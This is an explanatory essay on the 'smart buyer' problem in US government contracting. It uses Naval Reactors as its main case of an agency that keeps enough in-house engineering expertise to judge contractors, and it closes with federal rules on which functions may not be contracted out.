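# Naval Reactors and the smart buyer problem in government contracting

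## What a smart buyer is and how an agency stops being one

Naval Reactors is the office that runs the United States Navy's nuclear propulsion program. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, and contractors do much of its design and manufacturing work. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the program from the late 1940s and led it for more than three decades. A late-1960s hearing record of Congress's Joint Economic Committee lists his responsibilities as the design, development, procurement, installation and maintenance of the propulsion plants. People who think governments should keep their own engineers often point to Naval Reactors, because its staff know enough to direct its contractors.

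Many agencies that buy complicated things are in a weaker position, because their contractors often understand the product better than the officials who sign the contracts. Some of these agencies spend most of their budgets on contracts. Steven Kelman's *Remaking Federal Procurement*, a working paper from the early 2000s, put contracted products and services at 46% of the Defense Department's budget, 78% of NASA's and 94% of the Energy Department's.

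In *Sharing Power*, the public administration scholar Donald Kettl (1994) argued that a government must become a "smart buyer" to buy well under such conditions. A smart buyer can answer three questions: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and whether it received what it paid for. In *The Mythology of Privatization in Contracting for Social Services*, Van Slyke (2003) restated these questions and listed the staff an agency needs to answer them: people who have managed contracts, who know the policy field, who can bargain, and who can audit a program.

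### Where competition does the buyer's work

An agency buying ordinary goods hardly needs experts to answer the three questions, because other customers have already done most of the judging. Suppose it wants two hundred pickup trucks. Other fleet operators have worked out which features matter, so the agency can copy their requirements. Several manufacturers sell trucks, and their prices and repair records are easy to compare. If the trucks break down, the agency will know within months, and it can buy from someone else next time.

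A buyer can't get that information from the market when there are no other customers or competing sellers. One of Kettl's cases was the Energy Department's production of nuclear weapons. Nobody else may lawfully buy an American warhead, so the department has no market price to compare and no other customers whose complaints it might hear. Few companies can do the work. A defect may stay hidden for years because the government hopes never to use the weapons. Across his cases, which ranged from a federal telephone system to toxic waste cleanup, Kettl found that management problems grew as markets moved further from the competitive ideal, and that contracting out had often worsened the inefficiency it was meant to cure.

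Weapons and spacecraft moved into this kind of market in the 1950s. The best early account is the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. In 1958, military sales made up 5% of General Motors' business and 15% of Chrysler's. Among aircraft makers, the share ranged from 67% at Beech Aircraft to 99.2% at the Martin Company. A general buying trucks from General Motors could rely on the judgment of the civilians who drove them, but the government was almost the only judge of what Martin sold. These firms also had strong reasons to seek research contracts, because developing a weapon gave a company the knowledge to produce it and an advantage in winning the production contract that followed.

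A sole buyer, which economists call a monopsonist, has some power over a company that depends on it for 99% of its sales. *Three Essays on Public Procurement* (Huitink, 2017) argues that a government's power in a contract depends on how many other sellers it could turn to and how much of the sellers' revenue it provides, but leaves the argument for later researchers to test. This power rests on the threat to withhold money, which an official can use effectively only if he can tell good work from bad. The power is also limited. Lambright's *The NASA-Industry-University Nexus*, a history of NASA's dealings with its suppliers, describes how the agency struggled in its first years to attract the best aerospace firms. The Defense Department could offer the same firms long production runs and let them keep their patents. NASA's founding law gave the government title to inventions unless the agency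 waived it, and companies quietly warned one another about this.

Complexity does not always drive bidders away, either. Huitink expected it to have two opposing effects. A difficult product scares off firms that fear the risk, but a simple one may attract so many competitors that each firm doubts it can win and does not bid. In a sample of federal information technology purchases, the two effects mostly cancelled out. He thought they might be stronger in large programs that run for many years, such as weapons. Competition can also be thin outside high technology. Van Slyke interviewed public and nonprofit managers in New York State about welfare services and found little competition among providers and too few public managers able to oversee them. He asked why governments contract at all without competition or enough capable managers.

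### How the knowledge goes

An agency can lose its experts without anyone deciding that it should. This often starts with a ceiling on the number of federal employees. When the work grows but the ceiling stays the same, managers hire a contractor, whose employees don't count toward the limit. President Kennedy suspected this was happening in 1961, when he asked Bell to find out how far agencies were using contracts to avoid the limits on what they could do directly.

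Pay has the same effect. In the years before 1962, federal pay raises had gone mostly to the lower grades. The Bureau of the Budget found that, as a result, many officials in charge of major research programs earned substantially less than people at universities and companies who were working on subordinate parts of the same programs. Talent was also scarce, because the national supply of scientists and engineers was growing by 6% a year while the number working in research and development was growing by 10%. Contractors could outbid the government for engineers, often with the government's own money, since some of them had almost no other customers.

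An agency that has lost enough of its engineers still has to write specifications and review designs, so it signs contracts for technical support. By 1962 a class of organizations, including the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE, existed to supply this support, known in the trade as "systems engineering and technical direction". The engineers who stay at the agency now prepare budgets, track schedules and brief their superiors about work that other people do. Some are good at this, but a turbine engineer who spends ten years in meetings loses some of his engineering skill.

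This makes the next recruit harder to find. The Defense Science Board's *Government In-House Laboratories* (1962), a study by the Pentagon's outside scientific advisers, traced the weaknesses of military laboratories to poor pay, badly applied regulations and a lack of significant assignments. Clifford Furnas, who led the study, first asked thirty people for their views, many of them heads of laboratories in government, industry and universities. Twenty of the thirty listed the working environment among the conditions for success, including salary, sensible personnel rules and intelligent colleagues. Several complained bitterly of waiting four or five years for facilities that the laboratory clearly needed. One director of a government laboratory had given up on the civil service and proposed handing every federal laboratory to a nonprofit contractor. A good young engineer who hears such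 complaints will probably go to work for the company, which has the interesting problems.

With weaker recruits, the agency is less able to do the next job itself or to judge whoever does it, so it contracts out that job too. In public services, Van Slyke wrote, governments that cut their workforces end up dependent on their contractors for information and less able to hold them to account. He cited a 1997 finding by Congress's auditors that monitoring was the weakest link in privatization. The process is hard to stop because no single step looks like a mistake. The Bureau of the Budget noted that a series of contracts, "each wholly justified when considered on its own merits", could together erode the government's ability to manage its programs.

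Bell and his co-signers wanted the government to keep relying on outside institutions for research and development, but they worried about who would be in charge. Federal spending on this work had risen from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion, more than 80% of it through outside institutions. The secretary of defense and the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose agencies all relied on contracts, took part in the review. Bell and his co-signers wrote that government needed enough competence of its own to keep outside advice from becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking". They thought that some agencies, the Defense Department above all, had come dangerously close to letting contract employees do the work of senior officials. They asked for better pay in the higher grades, fewer layers of review, more authority for laboratory directors, and hard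 problems for government laboratories to work on. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, President Kennedy (1962) approved the report and pressed Congress to act on pay that session.

It is harder to say how much came of it. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) put federal research spending for 1969 at $17.3 billion, with about the same share going outside government as in 1962. A steady share is little evidence of whether the people inside government had got better or worse. *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a post on the defense-buying history blog Acquisition Talk, blames Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's budget reforms, which moved money from the services' own technical bureaus into large programs destined for contractors. That is one writer's reading,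 and the post also mentions a 1966 review that rated government laboratories as comparable to industry. The Defense Science Board had also said that it was describing a trend and that some federal laboratories were first-rate.

Thirty years later, two other scholars called this condition the "hollow state." Milward and Provan's *Governing the Hollow State* uses the term as a metaphor for the growing use of third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. In Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015), H. Brinton Milward wrote that in some fields a visitor could wander for days without meeting a government employee who delivers health care or job training. He worried that contracting could outgrow a government's ability to control it, but he also held that governments can get reasonable performance from contractors in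 the right circumstances. A hollow state might still be well run if its few remaining officials understand the contractors' work. The more serious case is the hollowed-out agency, which keeps its legal responsibility for a task after losing the staff who understood it.

### What a weak reviewer costs

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the quality of the people who review a contractor's work. A contractor submits 100 designs, of which 20 have a serious defect, and two buyers review them. Each buyer wrongly rejects 5% of the good designs, or 4 of the 80. The only difference is that the first buyer catches 90% of the defective designs and the second catches 30%.

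| | Catches 90% of defects | Catches 30% of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs accepted | 76 | 76 |
| Bad designs accepted | 2 | 14 |
| Total accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Total rejected | 22 | 10 |
| Rejections that were mistakes | 4 of 22 | 4 of 10 |

The first buyer approves 78 designs, of which 2 are bad, or about 1 in 40. The second approves 90, of which 14 are bad, or close to 1 in 6. Yet the second buyer looks better on the measures a busy ministry is likely to watch, because it approves more designs and argues less with the contractor. Its objections are wrong 40% of the time, against 18% for the first buyer, so its managers may reasonably learn to side with the contractor in a dispute. The agency would then become even less able to refuse the contractor's designs.

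So far the contractor's behavior has stayed fixed, but it could change with the buyer's ability to detect defects. If a shortcut saves the contractor $1 million but it must pay $2 million when the buyer finds out, the shortcut is worth an average of 1 − 2*p* million dollars, where *p* is the chance of detection. The contractor would gain an average of $400,000 with a buyer who catches 30% of defects and lose an average of $800,000 with one who catches 90%. Below a detection rate of 50%, shortcuts are profitable on average, which gives the contractor a reason to do worse work. If shortcuts doubled the number of defective designs to 40, the weaker buyer would accept 85 designs, of which 28, or nearly a third, would be bad.

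In principle, heavier penalties could make up for poor detection. At a 30% detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 million to deter the same shortcut. But an agency with only one possible supplier may find it hard to impose such a penalty, and an agency whose objections are wrong four times in ten would find it hard to defend one in court. The calculation overstates how readily real contractors cheat, because they also have reputations to protect and engineers who take pride in their work. It still applies to honest neglect, however, since a firm choosing between another month of testing and an earlier delivery faces roughly the same incentives even if nobody there intends any harm.

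### Which skill the buyer needs

This leaves open what a smart buyer needs to know. Kelman, who ran the federal office for procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, argued that government need not know how to produce the computers, schools or job training it buys. It does need to develop a business strategy, which includes specifying requirements and choosing the type of contract and the incentives, then select the right suppliers and administer the contract after signing. Taking Kettl's argument further, he wanted agencies that spend most of their money on contracts to treat "contracting management" as a core competence, with the attention of their most senior people. He also admitted that the reforms he had led in the 1990s, which cut back rules and gave officials more discretion, had largely overlooked contract administration.

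His argument is persuasive for products like laptops, which the market has already tested. It is less so for work that nobody has done before, because there each of his three skills requires technical judgment. An official cannot specify requirements for a new kind of reactor without some idea of what a reactor can be made to do. Choosing a supplier also requires technical judgment. Around 1960, NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, had to pick a company to build a large rocket engine. According to his diary, which Lambright quotes, three of the five bidders were almost level on technical merit, but one of the five put the total cost at $138 million, another at $69 million and a third at $44 million. A bidder already out of the running had offered $24 million. That price might have tempted a buyer skilled only in contracts. Glennan, who had a board of technical specialists to advise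 him, took it as proof that the company did not understand how hard the job was.

In contract administration, too, somebody has to decide which tests to demand and whether an odd result comes from a fault in the instrument or in the machine.

The agency could also hire an independent firm to review a design, and a good one might reach the 90% detection rate of the better buyer. This is probably the best defense of Kelman's position, and the Bureau of the Budget accepted part of it, allowing in its report that the executive in charge need not be a scientist so long as he could understand the technical issues. But advisers disagree, and some have interests of their own. By 1962 it was already widely accepted that a firm paid to advise on a system should not then compete to supply it. An official who cannot follow the argument between two advisers can only choose the one he trusts, which leaves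 the decision to that adviser.

People who held the opposite view from Kelman's thought a buyer developed judgment by doing some of the technical work itself. Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA center that developed the Saturn rockets, kept a distinctive engineering capability in-house even after his team took on managing many outside projects. He called this the "dirty hands" philosophy, and American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* traces it to the team's years of active research and development work. Acquisition Talk reports that David Bell made a related point to Congress in 1962. He said a government finds out which skills it must keep only in the course of development, so some of its own work has to overlap with the contractor's. Bell thought the buyer learned through this overlap, even though an accountant would see it as duplication.

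How much a buyer must know depends on whether it wants to check a contractor's claims, find what the contractor left out, or direct the design. If a company reports that a pump will run for 10,000 hours, a trained engineer with care and time can check whether the test data support that figure. Finding an omission takes more knowledge. The company may have run every test on a level floor, although the pump will go into a submarine that pitches and dives. Checking the data would not reveal this problem, because nothing in them is false. Noticing it usually takes someone who has watched similar machines fail. Directing the design takes the most knowledge, because the buyer must be able to say that the plant should have a different pump or work without one. That usually takes someone who has designed similar machines.

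The middle level matters most to the detection rates in the example. A contractor who has taken a shortcut is unlikely to write it down, so even a diligent buyer may catch only 30% if they can only check claims.

Critics saw early that the highest level has drawbacks. The Defense Science Board agreed with Bell that government should be a "sophisticated buyer", but it feared that officials would supervise research contractors so tightly that they shut out the creativity they were paying for. Ten years later the Commission on Government Procurement (1972) blamed government designers for some of the trouble in weapons programs. Before asking industry to compete, agencies had combined attractive features from their own laboratories, the operating commands and various contractors into one specification. The pieces often did not fit together, the systems became too elaborate, and firms had little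 left to compete over because the government had already chosen the approach. This is a serious objection to a buyer that directs the design, as Naval Reactors does, but much less so to one that checks claims and looks for omissions. The commission also objected to how many groups shaped the design, a problem that a single office responsible for the whole plant might avoid.

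## How Naval Reactors stays able to judge its contractors

Naval Reactors is responsible for the whole propulsion plant, including disposal of the spent fuel, so it cannot blame anyone else if a reactor fails. Yet contractors employ most of the people who do the work.

NASA (2003), the second volume of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, gives a detailed account of how Naval Reactors handles its contractors. NASA and the Navy had set up a joint team in August 2002 to compare their safety practices in human spaceflight and submarines. The team relied mostly on a few meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and a senior official of the office signed the description as accurate. The volume is therefore better evidence of how the office intends to work than of how often its people fall short.

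### Who does what

The sizes in this table date from 2003, when NASA collected them.

| Group | Work | Size in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, Washington | Sets requirements, approves designs, settles disputes | About 380 people, including 300 engineers |
| Field offices | Watch over laboratories, shipyards and training sites | About 240 people |
| Bettis and Knolls laboratories | Design the plants and support them in service | About 5,500 people |
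| Bechtel Plant Machinery | Does engineering work and buys equipment | One company |
| Critical suppliers | Make the components | 30 to 35 companies |
| Shipyards | Build, overhaul and service the ships | Four public, two private |
| The fleet | Operates the plants | 103 reactors, including training plants |

The Energy Department owns the two laboratories, and contractors run them. The laboratories work only for Naval Reactors, and many of its suppliers depend on it for a large part of their sales. There was about one government official for every nine laboratory employees, not counting supplier or shipyard employees. The government had too few people to do the design work itself, or even to repeat all of it as a check.

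Funding has grown since then. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, Congress provided $2.134 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $2.394 billion for 2027. The Navy pays for further propulsion work from its own budget. The Energy Department's account supported an average of 230 federal employees in fiscal 2025, below the approved level of 246. Those figures probably leave out people on the Navy's payroll, so they do not show that the staff has shrunk since 2003. The 2027 request includes $71.8 million, or 3% of the total, for the federal employees' pay, training and running costs. Even if the Navy pays for the same number of additional employees, the government's own experts cost little compared with the work they oversee.

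### Why Rickover wanted the experts at headquarters

Rickover explained the purpose of this arrangement to a House subcommittee on May 13, 1970, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970). He described the Pentagon's policy as giving technical jobs to industry while government people managed. He granted that this sounded like a good idea, but said the Navy would not have had one successful nuclear propulsion plant if it had accepted what industry offered.

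Rickover's argument rested partly on the different interests of industry and the Navy. He said that a company has to make a profit to survive, and that experience showed industry did not want tight specifications or tight inspection. The Navy, however, has to operate and maintain whatever it buys. He concluded that only a government group could give an "independent customer appraisal" of development work and feed the lessons of operation back into the design. He told the subcommittee that some engineers from industry had asked him to relax a requirement, and that he had asked them whether they would design the submarine their way or his if their sons had to serve in it. He said they agreed at once that his way was right.

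He also thought that administrators and engineers make different kinds of decisions. An administrator can succeed by learning how people behave on average and being right often enough, but an engineer has to make a particular object work, and one bad detail can wreck an otherwise sound project. Someone trained only to manage would not know which detail to worry about.

The in-house technical capability Rickover had in mind was a strong headquarters, "such as my organization", that could direct private firms. He did not want the government to build more of its own submarines. When Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire congressman defending the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, asked whether the Navy's yards should keep their design staff, Rickover replied that the yards no longer designed new submarines and did not need to. He added that, since 1961, Portsmouth's costs for new nuclear submarines had run 25%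 to 125% above those of private yards for comparable ships.

This testimony came from the program's own director, who was asking Congress to support his way of working, and all four witnesses that day belonged to his office. Rickover said his contractors would back him up, but none of them was there to do so, and he did not say which offers he had turned down. His historical evidence was also thin. He attributed Germany's lead in aircraft design during the Second World War to its air force's in-house experts, which the German army and navy lacked, but the three services differed in many other ways.

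The argument about interests is stronger because it does not depend on his memory. A consulting firm could also be independent of the company whose design it reviews, but it would not have to deal with the reactor's problems for the next thirty years.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants to change the alloy in a valve that controls the flow of cooling water through a reactor, because the current alloy wears out too quickly. This example can illustrate the steps that NASA described.

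The laboratory first writes a recommendation, and it must reach its own view without asking headquarters beforehand what it would accept. Experts at the laboratory in every related field then review the recommendation. If one of them disagrees, the author must record the objection and explain why the recommendation does not follow it. An objection about reactor safety must go to the laboratory's general manager. The author sends the finished recommendation as a letter to headquarters and to interested people at the other contractors.

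Even at this stage the government needs to know a good deal, because it wrote the requirements for the valve, including how long it should last and how much shock it should survive in battle. Without that knowledge, the laboratory would be setting the standard for its own work. The rule against asking first also protects the laboratory's judgment. If its engineers learned what headquarters wanted before they wrote, officials might get their own opinion back.

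The letter goes to the headquarters engineer responsible for that kind of valve, whom the staff call the "cognizant engineer". This engineer asks other specialists for comments, questions the people who wrote it, consults more experienced colleagues, and decides whether to approve the proposal, approve it with comments or reject it. Much of this work is checking, for example, whether the alloy's wear tests ran long enough and at the right temperature, which an official who couldn't follow such tests would have to take on trust.

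Headquarters does not normally review all of a laboratory's calculations in depth, but it can ask the other laboratory to do so. This lets a small staff oversee a large one, but it depends on the second laboratory being independent. In 2003, a Bechtel subsidiary operated Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary operated Knolls. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the current director's April submission to a Senate subcommittee, refers to the program's sites together as the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. If both laboratories now answer to the same management, each may be slower to find fault with the other.

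The cognizant engineer then writes a reply and circulates it inside headquarters. One list names the people who must agree to it, and another names those who only receive a copy. Anyone on the second list can say that another specialist should be on the first. Everyone who must agree has to judge whether the reply is sound in their own field and whether the action as a whole is suitable. For the valve, they would probably include a materials specialist, an engineer from the fluid systems section and the project officer for the ships concerned.

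This is where headquarters has its best chance of finding something the laboratory left out. The new alloy might resist wear very well but contain a metal that becomes radioactive when particles of it pass through the reactor. A wear test would not reveal this, but a chemist who had dealt with contaminated pipes would ask about it. The government therefore needs people from several disciplines whose responsibilities overlap, and Naval Reactors deliberately assigns work this way. If their responsibilities were separate, the valve engineer might assume that someone else was handling radiation, and the radiation specialist might never hear about the valve.

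The director gets a pink copy of the reply as soon as it begins to circulate, and he can put it on hold. If the reviewers can't agree, their section heads try to settle the matter. If that fails, those who object write a dissent, and the director either decides or orders more analysis. The reactor safety section takes part as an equal and has no veto. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. In such cases his managers were supposed to look for objections themselves.

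To settle such a dispute on its merits, the director has to understand the engineering himself. Naval Reactors relies unusually heavily on his judgment because he holds technical authority, the power to set, interpret and waive technical requirements. In the rest of the submarine program, this power belongs to the Navy's chief engineer, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that the technical authorities consider acceptable. At Naval Reactors, the technical section heads and the project officers all report to the director, who can weigh the benefit of a safer valve against the delay to the ship. Decisions are quick and made by someone who understands both sides, but nobody else in the office can overrule a director who gives too much weight to the schedule.

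After approving the new alloy, headquarters sends its letter back to the contractors, who are still expected to object if they think the government has made a technical mistake. Bechtel Plant Machinery orders the valves. If the change would affect what sailors have to do, officers with recent sea experience review it, and a ship may test the new procedure under controlled conditions.

On a new ship, the valve goes through a seven-phase test program that starts with a visual check of the installation and ends at sea. A group with members from the shipyard, the field office, the laboratory and the crew must unanimously approve the test documents and results, and every member must be qualified on the plant. The government's member needs that qualification to understand the test data and cast a meaningful vote. Before the reactor first starts up, a headquarters team examines the crew and the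 director personally gives permission. The director also supervises the sea trials, as Houston did for two Virginia-class submarines in 2025.

Inspection begins at the factories that make parts such as valves. Inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks work on military contracts, watch the critical steps. Naval Reactors picks these inspectors individually and gives them its own technical instructions. At the shipyard, field office staff often arrive unannounced on any of the three daily shifts, and they can stop unsafe work. They may find that a welder has followed the written procedure but left grit inside the pipe, which an inspector who knew only the procedure could miss.

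Headquarters also sends the engineer responsible for a requirement to help audit the people carrying it out. The engineer sees whether the requirement works in practice, and the site can't satisfy him simply by filling in a checklist. For selected parts, auditors trace who installed the part, what training that person had, and which batch of metal the part came from.

Each site has to assess itself before a major audit, and headquarters marks the site down if its assessment missed a problem. This gives contractors a reason to report faults that the government might not have found, which raises the chance of detection without adding inspectors.

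GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some outside evidence of how thorough this oversight is. In the early 1990s it spent 14 months examining environmental, health and safety practices at Naval Reactors facilities, with full access to staff and records. NASA reported that GAO's review covered 919 formal audits of the laboratories by field offices over three years. Nearly all the problems recorded in those audits were minor, and GAO found no significant deficiencies.

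Suppose, finally, that one of the new valves sticks after two years at sea. The crew must report it, as the program requires for any departure from expected performance. The people involved meet quickly to establish the facts, without assigning blame, and look for causes in the procedures, material, personnel and design. Headquarters engineers review the proposed remedy, and other ships and sites receive the report. If the alloy is at fault, headquarters can change the specification so that the designers of the next plant have to account for the problem.

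To make that change, somebody has to recognize that a stuck valve on one ship and a worn valve on another come from the same problem. Otherwise each crew would repair its own valve and the next class of submarine would have the same fault. NASA kept its lessons in a database that program managers were supposed to consult, and it admitted that the system had room for improvement. A designer at Bettis finds the lesson in the requirement, even if he doesn't think to look for it.

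Requirements can help Naval Reactors judge its contractors only if people take them literally. NASA found that Naval Reactors sets requirements it expects designers to meet and rarely changes them. NASA itself often set goals it knew some designs would miss, and its managers signed waivers for the exceptions. Even a careful, well-argued waiver attracts less attention when it is one of hundreds than when almost everybody follows the rule.

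### How the office renews its knowledge

All of these steps depend on a few hundred people, many of whom could work elsewhere. Naval Reactors chooses them carefully. Three senior staff members and the director interview every engineer considered for headquarters. Most recruits start as naval officers and commit to five years. They take a basic course on reactors and then spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School. After five years, the office assesses them and offers the best a choice between staying in uniform and becoming civil servants. The Department of Energy still describes such a five-year training program as the typical source of Naval Reactors' federal employees.

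Naval Reactors watches its candidates work for five years before it offers them a permanent civilian job. An ordinary agency has to judge an engineer largely from an application and an interview. It usually advertises a vacancy, ranks the applicants against written criteria and pays the person it hires according to a federal grade. Naval Reactors also avoids some of the competition for new graduates, because a young officer has already agreed to serve for a fixed time on military pay.

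It is less clear that the office pays its permanent civilians unusually well. Its 2027 budget request works out to about $243,000 in salary and benefits per federal employee, but that may only reflect a senior workforce. The office selects its staff carefully but still has the pay problem that the Bureau of the Budget described in 1962. Houston told senators that the program's experts were in demand throughout the economy and that attracting well-qualified people was becoming harder.

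A weakness of the training is that the laboratories often teach headquarters staff about technical matters, so the government's reviewers learn partly from the people whose work they review. This is hard to avoid because few others have the knowledge, but headquarters staff could pick up a laboratory's mistaken assumptions.

Naval Reactors partly makes up for this by studying accidents elsewhere. Its staff learn about the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. Knolls also developed a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, with an emphasis on how managers should seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people in the program had taken it by May 2003, when 15 senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. NASA had no comparable requirement for its managers to train regularly in safety-critical decisions.

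Senior headquarters staff run the field offices, and many later return to fill the highest posts in Washington. A section head who has spent several years at a shipyard knows which requirements cause trouble there. The prospect of returning probably also helps an official avoid becoming too friendly with the local contractor, since his next job depends on headquarters. While in the field, he writes to the director every two weeks and talks to him privately at least as often. The heads of the contractors do the same, so the director can compare the two accounts.

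An executive order and later laws set the director's term at eight years, the longest that any military post carries by charter. Rickover had complained to the House Committee on Appropriations that short-term officers elsewhere in the Navy set the requirements for ships and bore no responsibility for the results. A director who serves eight years will still be in the job when many of his decisions start to cause problems. But even eight years is short compared with the life of a reactor design. Work on the plant for the Columbia-class submarine began in fiscal 2010, and construction of the first ship did not start until fiscal 2021.

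Naval Reactors needs a record of its technical decisions that outlasts its directors. In 2003 it conducted official business by letter and barred technical action by email. It also encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions. These help when someone proposes to drop an old requirement that seems pointless. If the file shows that the requirement was added after a pipe cracked in 1965, for example, an engineer can check whether the cause of the crack still exists. Without the file, he might keep a useless requirement out of caution or remove a necessary one.

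Some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how a good weld looks to an experienced welder. Naval Reactors names experts in processes from brazing to software control. These experts advise contractors across the program and pass on what they know. One laboratory was also planning to film lectures by specialists close to retirement.

Houston said the program had just refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines, the *Cheyenne* and the *Hampton*, with reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. It had not refueled a ship of that class for nearly 15 years. He credited expertise passed from one generation of staff to the next. He was asking for money at the time, but the refueling is stronger evidence that the program kept its knowledge than a description of its filing system.

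Naval Reactors also protects its judgment by controlling its own money. Congress gives it a separate appropriation within the Energy Department, and its own project officers manage the cost and schedule of reactor work. An engineer who wants another month of tests therefore doesn't have to persuade a program manager outside the organization.

Naval Reactors' contracts in 2003 also reduced what a laboratory could gain from cutting corners. The government reimbursed the laboratories' costs and paid them a fixed fee, with no bonuses. If a laboratory took a shortcut, the government would save the money and the fee would stay the same. The laboratory also had little financial reason to work quickly or cheaply, so headquarters had to know how long a job should take. Component suppliers usually worked for a fixed price and could keep whatever they saved, so the hand-picked inspectors mattered most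 in their factories.

None of this can fully replace practice in designing reactors. The Department of Energy said 22 years separated the Columbia-class propulsion plant from the one for the next attack submarine, the longest gap in the program's history. Core design and the design of whole plant systems are among the skills that have had too little use. The department also wrote that spending on buildings over the last decade had forced cuts in longer-term technology work, and that critical skills in the industrial base had atrophied. An agency seeking a larger budget has reason to stress such dangers, but the problem fits what von Braun and Bell believed about learning through technical work. Naval Reactors plans to keep its designers in practice by developing some of the new submarine's technology early and installing it in later Virginia-class ships. The budget request for future submarine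 technology rose from $67.5 million to $96.6 million.

### The safety record

By July 2003 the program had put reactors of 27 designs into 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation. NASA reported that the program had never had a reactor accident. The fleet and its training sites had 103 reactors in 2003, and the Energy Department's latest budget plans cover 96. Assuming an average of about 100 reactors, the total would be roughly 7,700 reactor-years by late 2026, though the program's own count may differ somewhat. The Department of Energy now refers to more than 75 years of safe reactor operation.

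The safety record covers only the ships' reactors. The nuclear-powered submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with everyone aboard. The Navy manages the risk of flooding through a separate program called SUBSAFE.

GAO reviewed more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from the program's nine land-based prototype reactors, going back to the start of their operation. It found that the events were typically insignificant, such as blown fuses and loose wires, and that staff had reviewed them thoroughly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, and its advisory committee on reactor safety also examine new naval designs. Beyond these reviews, there was little independent assessment of the plants' safety. The reactors are also designed with large safety margins and usually give operators time to respond, whereas NASA judged that a failure on the shuttle was more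 likely to turn quickly into a catastrophe.

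## What United States policy says must not be contracted out

Naval Reactors expects its engineers to work through a contractor's recommendation before they approve it. Other federal agencies follow general rules on contracting, which mostly concern who must make a decision. Only one of these rules, a policy letter from 2011, deals at any length with how much the agency itself must know.

### How the rules developed

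The oldest policy is Circular A-76, which the Bureau of the Budget issued in 1966. It directed agencies to buy commercial goods and services from private companies and to keep governmental work for federal employees. Later versions set up competitions for commercial work that federal employees already did. The agency described the job, its employees submitted a bid, and the agency compared their costs with those of private bidders. This was a sensible way to find out who could run a payroll office more cheaply. It suited technical analysis less well, because the comparison left out what the agency learned by doing the work.

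The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. This includes work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making government decisions. It excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice or recommendations. The act also requires agencies to list every year the work their employees do that is not inherently governmental, which a contractor might therefore take over. It does not require a list of the skills an agency must keep.

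The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, offers examples instead. A 1996 rule in the Federal Register added a subpart on inherently governmental functions, which includes one list of work that contractors must not do and another of work that they generally may. Some of the boundaries are odd. A contractor may help develop a regulation, for example, but may not draft the agency's testimony to Congress about it. When an agency is buying something, the two lists divide the work roughly like this:

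| An official must | A contractor may |
|---|---|
| Decide what the government will buy | Prepare feasibility studies and strategy options |
| Approve the documents that define requirements | Help write the statement of work |
| Vote on the board that selects the supplier | Help evaluate the technical proposals |
| Accept or reject the product | Inspect it |

In each row, the contractor may do the part that takes the most technical knowledge, while the official performs the act that commits the government. Under the regulation, work on the second list can become inherently governmental, depending on how the contractor does it or how the agency manages it. Before seeking bids, the agency must also state in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental functions. In deciding this, it should emphasize how far the circumstances would restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility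 or accountability of the officials who use the contractor's work.

By 2008 the government had several versions of the definition. The 2003 edition of Circular A-76, for example, referred to "substantial" discretion, while the FAIR Act required only discretion. Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the successor to the Bureau of the Budget, to settle on one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies*, a guide to the A-76 competitions, OMB judged the FAIR Act's wording reasonable and declined to expand it. In September 2011, OMB's procurement branch, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. The letter kept the FAIR Act's definition but gave agencies much fuller guidance on two other kinds of work: functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental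 ones and functions "critical" to the agency.

### The three categories

Under the letter, a function is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests. The first covers functions that by their nature exercise the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting someone. The second covers discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others are open, unless existing policy limits the choice to an acceptable range and officials meaningfully oversee it. A contractor who decides how often to test a pump is using discretion, but the contract and the agency's standards normally keep that choice within bounds. Deciding whether the government should build a reactor at all would be inherently governmental, because that choice is not limited in the same way.

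A contract usually passes the discretion test if an official can overrule the contractor. But OFPP added that the contractor must not be so deeply involved, or produce something so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively preempts the official's decision.

Functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones support official decisions without making them. Work falls into this category if it puts a contractor in a position to influence how officials use their authority. Most of the functions in the right-hand column of the table are of this kind. An agency must give special consideration to using its own employees for such work. If it hires a contractor, it has to guide the contractor's discretion, assign enough qualified officials to supervise, and guard against conflicts of interest.

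A critical function is one the agency needs in order to carry out its mission and keep control of its operations. Which functions are critical depends on the agency. Reactor analysis is critical to an office that runs reactors, but probably not to one that buys electricity from a company that owns some. Contractors may do critical work only if the agency keeps enough trained employees to understand its requirements, formulate alternatives, and manage and be accountable for the product. The agency must also be able to continue the work with its own staff or another firm if the contractor defaults.

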